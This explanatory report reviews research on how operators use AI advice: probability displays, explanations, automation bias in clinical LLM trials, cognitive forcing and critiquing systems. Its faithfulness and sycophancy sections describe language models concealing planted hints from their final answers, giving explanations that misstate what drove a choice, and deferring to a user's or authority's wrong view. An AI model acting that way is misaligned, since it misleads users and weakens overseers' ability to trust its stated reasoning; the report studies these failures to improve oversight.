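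The confidence information could change the best choice in the icing study but not in the vehicle study, which may help explain their different results. Tatasciore and colleagues report that advice in the icing study was right 89% of the time at high confidence and 25% at low confidence. Pilots could therefore do well by rejecting every low-confidence recommendation, and some reported doing that. In the vehicle study, even low-confidence advice was right 60% of the time. A student with no other information should therefore have accepted the advice at either confidence level, so the labels had the same weakness as a forecast that always leads to salting the roads.

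Suppose an operator can't check the advice, the two levels of confidence are equally common, and rejecting wrong advice means doing the right thing. With the icing aid's figures, the operator would act correctly in 57% of cases by accepting all advice and in 82% by rejecting low-confidence advice. With the vehicle software's figures, the operator would act correctly in 75% of cases with or without the confidence labels.

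The labels were of some use to the students, who could check the advice on the map and use a label to decide how much evidence to require before disagreeing. In the standard signal-detection model, an ideal operator with a *d*′ of 2 would gain about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy from the labels in the vehicle study, which is probably too little for an experiment with 131 people to detect. With the icing aid's figures, the same operator would gain about 5.5 points.

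Other differences may also have contributed. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that confidence information could help more when a second task leaves people less time to check the advice. The pilots had to fly an aircraft, while the students had only the vehicle task. The pilots were also experienced and could see whether their response to the ice was working. The reliability figures are the best explanation so far, but this explanation is untested because nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

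### Numbers, intervals, dots, scenarios and words

The forms in the table could all describe the same night, when the most likely low is 35°F and the chance of 32°F or below is 20%. The manager should salt if that chance is above 17%.

| Form | What the display might show | Can the manager tell that salting is worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "20% chance of freezing" | Yes |
| Interval | "80% chance of a low between 30 and 40°F" | No, because the chance of freezing could be only a little over 10% |
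| Dot plot | 20 dots along a temperature scale, four of them at or below 32°F | Yes, by counting |
| Scenarios | "Cloud stays: 37°F. Cloud clears: 31°F." | Only with the chance of each |
| Words | "Freezing unlikely" | No |

For a single yes-or-no decision, a numerical probability is the most direct form and has the best evidence behind it here. In *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions*, Joslyn (2021) reports that figures such as "30% chance" help people tell when a precaution is needed, and that they don't need higher education to benefit. Joslyn adds that the form has to suit the user's goal.

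The manager in the table needs to know the chance of crossing one temperature. An interval suits other decisions, such as how much spare fuel a flight should carry or how early a repair crew should be ready. A dot plot can serve several users at once, because one can count the dots below 32°F and another can count those below 28°F. Its designers hope people find counts easier to grasp than percentages. The road-salting experiment gives this idea little support, since participants did about equally well with "20 out of 100 days" and "20%". But the experiment compared wordings, and a picture might work differently.

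Scenarios are a poor way to convey probability, but they show the operator what to watch. A manager who sees the sky clear at nine in the evening knows, without waiting for a new forecast, that the colder outcome has become more likely. Long lists of scenarios lose this advantage. LeClerc quotes Major General Michael Walsh of the US Army Corps of Engineers, who told atmospheric scientists in 2013 that 61 models of a storm's track were no help to him and that "we need less data and more decision-level information."

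Words take the least effort to read, but they don't show which probabilities they cover. "Unlikely" could mean 10% to the writer and 30% to the reader, and those probabilities may call for different decisions. Tatasciore and colleagues dealt with this by teaching participants what each label meant. An organization can do the same if it trains everyone who sees the labels, but printing the number beside the word is simpler.

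### AI weather models

Weather services have recently begun to run machine-learning models alongside conventional ones, which calculate the physics of the atmosphere. *AICON* (2026) describes how Germany's weather service, DWD, introduced such a model. Forecasters compared it with other models almost daily to learn its properties and build trust in it. They judged its precipitation forecasts to be as good as those of ICON, the service's conventional model. In a few extreme situations, the new model underestimated the heaviest precipitation, as did other models in the comparison.

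This gave the forecasters something like a personal record of the model's behavior, which a single accuracy score can't provide. But the evaluation used no objective, quantitative measures, so it can't show whether the forecasters came to trust the model the right amount.

*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), a paper on the European forecasting center's own AI model, makes a similar point about trust. Forecasters want physically plausible weather patterns as well as good scores. The paper therefore includes case studies, such as the record snowfall on the US Gulf Coast in January 2025. The AI model predicted it ten days ahead, earlier than the center's conventional model, although its training data contained nothing comparable. The case is impressive, but one success can't establish calibration, which would require counting how often the model predicted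 such snowfalls and none came.

A forecast model with a low average error can still be inaccurate in the cases that matter most. *A Multidimensional Evaluation Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Based Ocean State Forecasts* (2026) examined three AI ocean models and found that errors were generally larger for extreme values than overall. A model could achieve a low average error partly by smoothing out eddies and fronts. If a display calculated its margin of error from all past forecasts, the margin would be too narrow in a storm, when a ship's officer most needs it.

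### Confidence stated by language models

A chatbot can add "I am 90% confident" to an answer, but it generates that phrase the same way it generates the rest of the answer. The phrase may reflect how often such answers are right, or it may only resemble what a confident expert would write. The analyst who asked a chatbot about the Chinese ship's cargo could have learned little from such a figure without a record of how accurate earlier figures had been.

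Users can easily correct a model's stated confidence if they have a record of how often its past answers were right. Suppose a model said it was "90% confident" in its answers to 200 questions of a certain type, and 150 of those answers were right. Users should then read "90%" as 75% for questions of that type. If a precaution is worth taking only above 80%, they would now decide against it. The 75% figure may not hold for other types of question or after the developer updates the model.

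A forecasting tool's track record can be misleading. *Programming Prescience* (2026), which concerns people who build forecasting bots, cites two problems with testing them. A model tested on past events may have had access to information published after the outcome, so the test may not measure its ability to predict. Users also struggle to work out what a test result implies for real forecasts. Developers can avoid the first problem by recording predictions before the events happen, but they may have replaced the model by the time the outcomes are known. The paper also cites evidence that people forecasting with AI assistance do as well as people working alone, and may do better, so the difficulty of checking these tools is no reason to dismiss them.

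### Do busy operators have time for probabilities?

Someone with a minute to decide may ignore or misread a probability. Storath and colleagues (2022) asked pilots about a tool to help them choose where to divert in an emergency. The pilots wanted a guarantee that they could trust it, and refused to work out during the emergency how far to trust it. They seemed to prefer an unobtrusive tool that supported their awareness throughout the flight to one that ranked airports when they had to decide. These early findings come from a small piece of work in progress, and what pilots want may differ from what would help them.

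The icing experiment is the best counterevidence. Its pilots made good use of changing confidence information even while flying approaches, which are among the busiest parts of a flight. But the aid's low-confidence advice was usually wrong, so they could apply a simple rule without calculation. A 60% label would have required them to weigh the advice against their own observations.

Participants in the road-salting game waited until the probability was nearly twice the correct threshold before salting. They were not flying an aircraft, so lack of time can't be the main reason. They needed the threshold, which LeClerc did not explain in the first experiment. In the second, he explained it but gave participants the recommendation each night without the probability, so they could not compare the probability with the threshold themselves.

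A display could show both the probability and the threshold for acting, for example "pump failure within the hour: 15%; reduce output above 10%". The operator then has one comparison to make and can see that the advice depends on the threshold. If the evening price has doubled the cost of reducing output, the operator can change the 10% to 20%. None of these experiments tested a display like this. For emergencies that leave no time even for this comparison, the organization would have to agree on the threshold beforehand, when the people who know the costs have time to discuss them.

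## Explanations and stated reasons: when they expose an error and when they persuade

A display that reads "pump failure within the hour: 15%" shows how likely a failure is, but not why the software expects one. If the display adds a reason, such as an overheating bearing, the operator should be able to catch the tool's mistakes. That argument has three premises:

1. The reasons on the display are the ones that produced the output.
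2. The operator can compare those reasons with the situation.
3. Comparing them takes less effort than doing the whole task unaided.

An operator who looks up the bearing temperature and finds it normal has good reason to doubt the forecast. But the software may have reacted to something other than the bearing, the plant may have no temperature sensor on it, or the reading may take so long to find that the operator would rather trust the forecast.

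### Can the operator check the reasons?

In earlier experiments, explanations often made people agree with a tool without helping them judge it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people do three sets of tasks with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People and the AI together did better than either alone, but adding explanations did not increase the gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

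Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, studied how AI predictions and explanations affect clinicians' diagnoses, using some models that were systematically biased. According to The Hospitalist, physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states each read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The AI's predictions were shown with image-based explanations to 226 clinicians and without them to 231. Accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with an ordinary model and its explanations. It fell by 11.3 points with a biased model, and adding explanations did not make up for the bias.

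Image explanations usually shade the parts of a scan that influenced the result. A doctor can see that the software used the lower left lung, but not how it classified the shadow there, so the shading looks much the same whether the diagnosis is right or wrong. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons in which AI predictions raised accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding shading raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

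*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a simple theory of such results: an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and spelling out the AI's reasoning is not enough. A route through a maze is hard to find but easy to check once someone has drawn it. By contrast, no explanation can let a nurse verify today that a patient will be back in hospital within a month. Fok and Weld think most tasks are closer to the nurse's, which limits what any explanation can do.

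They also distinguish between judging a person's reliance by its outcome and judging it by the strategy behind it. A nurse who follows a tool with an excellent record, in a case nobody could have checked, may be acting sensibly even if the tool turns out to be wrong. Explanations can improve outcomes only where the nurse has some way to tell when the tool is wrong.

The theory also fits the more encouraging results. RoboLeader's short reasons helped people reject bad detours because they could compare each reason with a message from command. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study in which clinicians with explanations were better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. But the review also links overreliance to explanations that people find highly reassuring. Expertise may help, since experts were less likely to follow wrong advice in some of the studies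 that *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviews.

### When checking is worth the effort

Even if people can check an answer, they may decide not to. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) uses a cost-benefit account from behavioral economics, in which people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they gain from it. If an explanation doesn't reduce that effort, it shouldn't reduce overreliance either, which could be why so many earlier experiments found no benefit.

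Checking is a precaution, like salting a road, so the same comparison of cost and average loss applies. If a check takes *c* minutes, the tool is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the check reveals a share *h* of those errors, and a missed error costs *L* minutes of later work, checking saves time on average when

*c* < *e* × *h* × *L*

In an invented example, a technician uses AI-written maintenance advice that is wrong 10% of the time. Checking the advice catches 80% of the errors, and each missed error wastes 40 minutes. Each check therefore prevents an average loss of 3.2 minutes, so the technician should read a highlighted passage if it takes one minute, but not search a manual for ten. If the developer reduces the error rate to 2%, a check prevents an average loss of only about 38 seconds, and the passage is no longer worth reading.

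However, the person who checks a recommendation often doesn't bear the loss if it is wrong. For example, checking takes an extra minute of a hurried doctor's time, but a mistake harms the patient.

Easy checks can also be bad. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 members of the American public to judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about conservation. Each person judged 15 answers, such as where a study took place or what it found, and about 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, a second saw the three passages whose wording best matched the answer, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

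The table gives the average time for correct judgments. The other two columns are calculated from the published averages for accuracy and acceptance, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| What participants could consult | Time per judgment | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 91% | 26% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 84% | 19% |
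| AI-written explanation | 25 seconds | 98% | 60% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (86%, 83% and 81%), because people with explanations made up for most of the wrong answers they accepted by accepting nearly all the right ones. A developer who measured only accuracy and speed might well have chosen the explanations. The type of help made no difference to accuracy for short answers such as a location, but people with explanations did significantly worse on lists and summaries than those with the full article.

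The experiment tested explanations under unfavorable conditions. Irons and colleagues instructed the language model to justify each answer, right or wrong, although it sometimes explained why an answer was incorrect. They told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. Participants therefore mistook a one-sided defense for a check, and they couldn't open the article to verify the answer themselves. A real product could easily mislead its users in the same way if its developers ask a model to defend an answer it has already given.

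*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that when people had both evidence and explanations to validate a model's decisions, the evidence was a central source of information and the explanations generally complemented it. This is a reasonable role for an explanation, which can direct a reader to the right passage but can't replace it.

### Do the stated reasons match what drove the answer?

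Many language models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning "faithful" if it reflects what led to the answer. The reasoning may be unfaithful because a model can produce a plausible justification for an answer it has already reached.

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation reveals what influenced its answer by planting a misleading clue and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Some hints gave a professor's supposed opinion, and others appeared to come from a leaked answer key. Young then took the 10,506 responses that gave the suggested wrong answer and searched them for words related to the hint.

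In 55.4% of these cases, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer. It mentioned the hint in both in 32.4% of cases, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. Someone who read only the answer would therefore have missed the hint about two-thirds of the time. The share of cases in which only the reasoning mentioned the hint varied by model, from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

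These figures measure faithfulness only indirectly. A keyword search misses paraphrases, and a model that mentions a hint may not have been swayed by it. Young also counted every response that matched the hint's wrong answer, which would include any the model would have given without the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026), a companion paper, shows how much the method matters. One automated judge rated 69.7% of the models' reasoning as faithful, while another method gave 82.6%.

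Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used a different test of faithfulness, which measures whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. This is closer to what an operator needs. Suppose a model decides that a patient has heart disease but gives a different answer for a patient who differs only in age. A faithful explanation of the first answer should have mentioned age.

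Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases about health, business and ethics. Five other AI models predicted the answer to the second case in each pair, once with the explanation of the first answer and once without. The researchers then calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation had delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

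For example, if predictions are right 75% of the time without explanations and 82% with them, the error rate falls from 25% to 18%, a gain of 0.07/0.25, or 28%. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations were also more useful than those from other models, even stronger models, that had given the same answer. This suggests that the models had some information about themselves that other models lacked.

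However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the vehicle continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

The predictors were AI models, and people might make better or worse use of the same text. Still, the results are evidence against dismissing written reasons altogether. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) similarly argues that unfaithfulness doesn't justify rejecting all of them. But an operator has to judge one particular explanation, and a misleading one may look like any other.

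According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, which check whether a model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but use different methods. Google DeepMind has studied the subject in separate research but doesn't report such tests systematically in its frontier safety reports.

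In medicine, *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in current evaluations. The closest clinical study it found removed steps from three models' reasoning to see whether their answers changed. If an answer stayed the same, the step might have been unnecessary, or the remaining text might have contained the same information.

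An operator can use a reason without knowing whether it drove the answer. If the software attributes a warning to an overheating bearing and the bearing is dangerously hot, the operator should act, even if the software was responding to the word "urgent" in a maintenance note. But if someone later writes "urgent" in a note about a healthy pump, the software may raise a false alarm that an operator who believed the stated reason would not expect. Faithfulness, meaning whether the stated reason is what produced the answer, therefore matters more for learning when to distrust a tool than for checking a single claim against the evidence.

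### Trials with wrong advice from language models

Professionals can follow bad advice even when it comes with no explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The review calls it plausible that the fluent, assured prose of language models makes this more likely, but reports finding no study that tested this directly.

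Recent trials show that doctors are vulnerable to wrong advice from large language models. In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

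The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of the participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician. If the flawed advice lowered scores only in the three altered cases, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points.

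This design compares wrong advice with right advice, so it can't show whether the wrong advice left physicians worse off than no advice. Some might have made the same mistakes unaided. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* includes a comparison with physicians who had no AI. Physicians who saw a wrong suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 cases (57%), and physicians without the AI gave it in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference was not significant. Counting how often people agree with wrong advice can therefore overstate how much the advice influenced them.

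*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether written reasoning protects doctors from a model's errors. The researchers asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's errors in place.

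Radiologists who saw the AI's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

Their figures on wrong diagnoses give little support to that conclusion. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain output. The reasoning was therefore no better than the plain output at exposing errors, though it was much safer than the ranked list, whose wrong first choice radiologists followed 80% of the time.

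The radiologists also paid little attention to whether the reasoning was right. When GPT-4's diagnosis was correct, they followed it 90.8% of the time if the step-by-step explanation was correct and 94.0% if it was wrong. Part of the benefit of step-by-step explanations probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave plain output. The benefit remained in a statistical model that adjusted for this difference, but it was not significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three forms of output were equally right or equally wrong.

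In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped less-experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased answers markedly reduced the benefit, and additional reasoning from the model did not restore it.

A check from outside the model may work better than more explanation from the model itself. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on standard tests, along with a numerical rating and a colored light for each recommendation. The ratings were averages from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points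 higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the ratings, because the physicians saw them together.

### Citations that seem to support the claim

A citation should make advice easier to check, because the reader can open the source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied how physicians use citations. Their system, CORA, searches medical texts and passes the best passages to a language model, which answers from them and lists the ones it used. Forty-six physicians answered 16 dermatology questions each. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and the cited texts, marked whether each text supported that answer, and could change their own.

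Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians' judgment of the citations helped predict whether CORA was right. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question found at least one supporting citation, and 65.8% of the time otherwise.

When CORA was wrong and the physician had started with the right answer, physicians who saw no supporting citation kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a citation supported CORA kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The comparison covers only 48 decisions. The researchers also did not control which citations looked supportive, so part of the difference may have arisen because physicians who already found CORA's answer persuasive were more likely to think its citations supported it.

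An accurate source can still support a wrong answer. For example, a guideline might correctly state that a cream treats rosacea when the patient has lupus. Chanda and colleagues note that a text can cover the right disease and drug without containing the evidence needed to settle the question. The physicians did not reliably notice when that evidence was missing, even though the software had highlighted the relevant sentences.

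Physicians in the same study were also sometimes too skeptical. In 219 decisions, either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. Always switching to CORA's answer would have been right in 171 of these (78%), but the physicians ended up right in 64%. When they saw no supporting citation, they rejected 33 right answers and 23 wrong ones. Rejecting unsupported answers lowered accuracy in this study, though it is still sensible if a wrong treatment does much more harm than a missed improvement.

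Asking another language model to assess the sources may not solve the problem. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that four models were influenced by whether a source sounded methodical, but treated sources with impossible statistics almost the same as sources with valid ones. Letting the models reason first did not help. People make a similar mistake when they trust a report because of its professional format, as those who received the report on the Chinese ship apparently did.

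### Advice that agrees with the user

Language models also tend to go along with what a user seems to believe, which is called sycophancy. Young found some evidence of this using hints from a supposed professor. In 2,037 responses, the models gave the wrong answer the professor favored. They mentioned the professor in both their reasoning and their answer in 58.8% of these responses, and only in their reasoning in 38.7%. Their compliance was therefore more visible with this hint than with the others. But the two scoring methods in *Lie to Me* differed by 43 percentage points on the same type of hint, so it is unclear how openly models defer to authority.

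Agreement from a sycophantic tool is weak evidence that an assessment is right. In an invented example, an analyst's first assessments are right 70% of the time. An independent tool agrees with 90% of the right assessments and 30% of the wrong ones, so its agreement raises the chance that an assessment is right from 70% to 87.5%. A sycophantic tool agrees with 95% of the right assessments and 80% of the wrong ones, so its agreement raises the chance only to about 73%. Both tools will write a confident paragraph in support, and the analyst will probably feel equally reassured by both.

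The wording of a request can therefore make the answer less useful. An analyst who asks a chatbot to confirm that an item on a cargo list is a weapons component has put a guess into the question. Asking what the item could be, and what would distinguish the possibilities, avoids suggesting an answer.

### What a checkable recommendation contains

General warnings are a poor substitute for something the operator can check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomized trial in which notices saying "ChatGPT can make mistakes" failed. It also summarizes an experiment in which 77 people worked with a language model that gave plausible misinformation. The participants who relied on the model least took care to understand the task, while the most reliant often skipped that step, copied whole paragraphs and accepted misinformation even when they hesitated.

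A written recommendation can give the operator something specific to look up. The table shows an invented one for the pump.

| Part | Text on the display |
|---|---|
| Claim | Pump A's bearing is overheating. Switch to pump B before 15:00. |
| Evidence | Bearing temperature rose from 62 to 81°C since 09:00, while the pump's load stayed the same. |
| Where to look | Sensors T-17 and T-18 on the bearing; load chart for pump A. |
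| What would make it false | T-18 still reads about 62°C, which would suggest that T-17 is faulty. |

The operator can check this in less than a minute by opening two readings and a chart, without working out which of a hundred measurements matter. The last line is the least common in existing tools and may be the most useful, because it points the operator to evidence against the recommendation. Irons and colleagues report that explanations that give the case for and against a claim have shown promise in other studies, though they may not eliminate overreliance.

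The format doesn't guarantee that the content is true. A language model could invent the 81°C just as fluently, so conventional software should copy the readings from the sensors and link each one to its source. The model might also suggest a test that the recommendation would pass even if it were wrong. For example, if T-17 and T-18 share faulty wiring, they will agree even while the bearing is cool. An engineer who knows the plant would have someone measure the bearing with a handheld thermometer, and the developers could put that instruction on the display. None of these trials tested a recommendation in this four-part form, so we don't know how often operators would look at the second sensor.

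## When and in what form to give advice

A recommendation that comes with evidence and a test, like the one for the pump, can still mislead an operator who reads it before looking at the plant. People give too much weight to what they learn first and adjust too little to later evidence, which psychologists call anchoring. Early advice also affects which evidence operators look for. An operator who has just read that a bearing is overheating will check the bearing's temperature and may never open the chart that shows a blocked filter. The airline pilots in the flight-planning experiment similarly examined the alternative to the computer's route more critically than the route itself.

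*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes a study of trainee anesthesiologists in which those who made the best decisions reached an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept every possibility open did not do much better. The timing and form of software's advice can encourage or discourage the habit of testing an early conclusion.

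### One conflict in five forms

Suppose the westbound flight and a southwest-bound flight are both flying at 480 knots at 35,000 feet, on courses that converge at 40 degrees. If neither turns, the westbound flight will pass three miles behind the other in about eight minutes. The westbound pilot has just told the controller about a storm ahead on the right, but nobody has entered the storm into the software. The flights and messages are invented, but the distances follow from the geometry if an aircraft turns at once and keeps its speed.

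| Form of advice | What happens | What the controller must still work out |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation first | The warning appears with "Turn westbound flight 10° right: pair pass 7 miles apart." The controller accepts or rejects it. | Whether anything rules out the turn, and whether another action would be better |
| Own judgment first | The warning appears without advice. The controller enters a plan, sees the recommended turn, and keeps or changes the plan. | A complete solution, and then which of the two is better |
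| Critiquing | The controller enters a plan. If it is a 10° left turn for the westbound flight, the display shows "Pair would pass less than 1 mile apart." If the software finds no fault, nothing appears. | A complete solution, and another one after an objection |
| Evidence for and against | The display lists a few options. The controller selects one, such as "turn southwest-bound flight 10° right", and reads "For: 7 miles apart. Against: enters a busier sector." The controller then selects others. | Which options to examine, how to weigh the evidence, and what is missing from it |
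| Display of limits | The controller selects the westbound flight. A ring around it shows in red every heading that would bring the pair within 5 miles, from about 21° left to 5° right. | Which safe heading to use, and whether to change an altitude, a speed or the other flight's course instead |

The recommended turn would take the westbound flight toward the storm. A controller who reads the recommendation first has to remember the storm while looking at advice that seems complete. A controller who has to plan first will probably think of the storm, because the pilot has just mentioned it, and turn the southwest-bound flight instead. The critiquing software would accept that good plan, but it would also accept a right turn into the storm, because it checks only the distance between aircraft. The list of evidence also leaves out the storm, but it shows the controller another way to solve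 the conflict. The ring shows that the controller can't use a small left turn to get around the storm, because every heading up to about 21° left is red.

### Making people think before they see the advice

"Cognitive forcing" techniques make people think about a problem before they rely on an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of these techniques with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to replace and was right for 75% of the meals.

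Two simple designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of them also showed a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain. In the forcing designs, participants either answered before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to get it. Some participants also worked without AI. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient. The figures for right suggestions are calculated from the other two columns.

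| Design | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | All meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (same meals) | 40% | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 72% | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 67% | 27% | 57% |

Forcing reduced the share of people who followed a wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%, but people using the forcing designs still did much worse on those meals than people without AI. Overall, they were no more accurate than people using the simple designs, because a small loss on right suggestions roughly canceled the gain on wrong ones. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting half a minute.

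Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favorable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the differences in average ratings were small. On a five-point scale, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple ones (2.95 against 2.64), but they did not find the task harder. They also trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), though neither of these two differences was significant.

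More worryingly, participants who trusted the AI more, or liked the system more, did worse when its suggestion was wrong. A hospital that lets its staff choose between two designs after a short trial could easily end up with the one with which they catch fewer errors. People may also want one thing in principle and another in use. In an informal poll at a talk, only three of more than 100 people told Miller that they would prefer a friend who announces an answer to one who comments on their own ideas. The names he gave the two friends, Bluster and Prudence, may have influenced the vote.

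Forcing helped some people more than others. Among participants who said they enjoy effortful thinking, the share who got both ingredients right despite a wrong suggestion rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. Both groups improved by similar amounts at the easier step of finding the ingredient to remove.

Professionals may underuse advice when they make their own judgment first. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies in which radiologists who judged an X-ray first made less use of the AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. They may have anchored on their own first answer. Asking for a judgment first therefore suits operators who are about as good as the tool or have information it lacks, but is a poor choice when the tool is much better and the operator has nothing to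 add.

### Critiquing the operator's plan

A critiquing system, or critic, checks the operator's plan and displays a message only if it finds a fault. A technical report from DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defense research center, notes that critics can work with limited knowledge. This makes them suitable for open-ended work, where developers can't put everything relevant into the software, and for users who are unwilling to give up the decision. For example, software that only measures the distance between aircraft can warn against the left turn. To recommend the best turn, it would also need information about storms, fuel and the pilots' requests.

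Researchers have tested a critic in blood banks. Before a transfusion, a medical technologist may have to work out which antibodies in the patient's blood would attack donated red cells. The technologist tests the blood against cells with known markers and rules out the antibodies that don't fit the reactions. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) gave one group of technologists a critic and another group no decision support. The group with the critic had a significantly lower misdiagnosis rate across four cases (*p* < 0.000005).

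A *p* value that small makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes the critic prevented. The study compared critiquing with no support, so it can't show that critiquing works better than a recommendation. It does show that technologists can benefit from software that lets them do the work themselves, which is useful when an organization also wants to maintain their skills.

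Antibody identification suits a critic because technologists follow known rules and can record each step on a computer. An air traffic controller's plan, however, exists only in the controller's head until he or she types it or says it over the radio. If the radio call comes first, the critic's objection arrives after the aircraft has begun to turn. *Evaluation of a Decision Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* (2022) describes a related aid for air traffic control, which offers support depending on the quality of the controller's decisions. The designer of such an aid has to choose a threshold strict enough to warn controllers while they still have time to respond, but not so strict that it interrupts them over plans that are safe but untidy.

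As with the checks on target lists, people may take the lack of a message as approval, so the display should list what the software has and hasn't checked, for example "distance checked; weather not checked". Critics also can't help with a problem the operator hasn't noticed, because the operator hasn't made a plan for them to examine. The controller would still need an alert that the two aircraft were converging.

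### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller proposes what he calls "evaluative AI". The software narrows the possibilities to a few likely ones without marking one as the best. The operator picks one to examine, and the software displays the evidence for and against it. The operator can then examine the others in any order before deciding. In his example, a doctor is trying to identify a skin lesion, and the software reduces seven possible diagnoses to three. When the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the display lists the lesion's color, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and the lesion's asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of color as evidence against it.

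Le and colleagues built such a tool for house prices. It gives each fact about a house a weight:

weight = log [*P*(*x* | *h*) / *P*(*x* | not *h*)]

Here *h* is a hypothesis, such as "this house has a high price", and *x* is a fact, such as "the house is new". *P*(*x* | *h*) is the share of high-priced houses that are new. In an invented example, 60% of high-priced houses are new and 20% of the others are, so being new triples the odds of a high price, and the weight is log 3, or about 1.1. A negative weight counts against the hypothesis.

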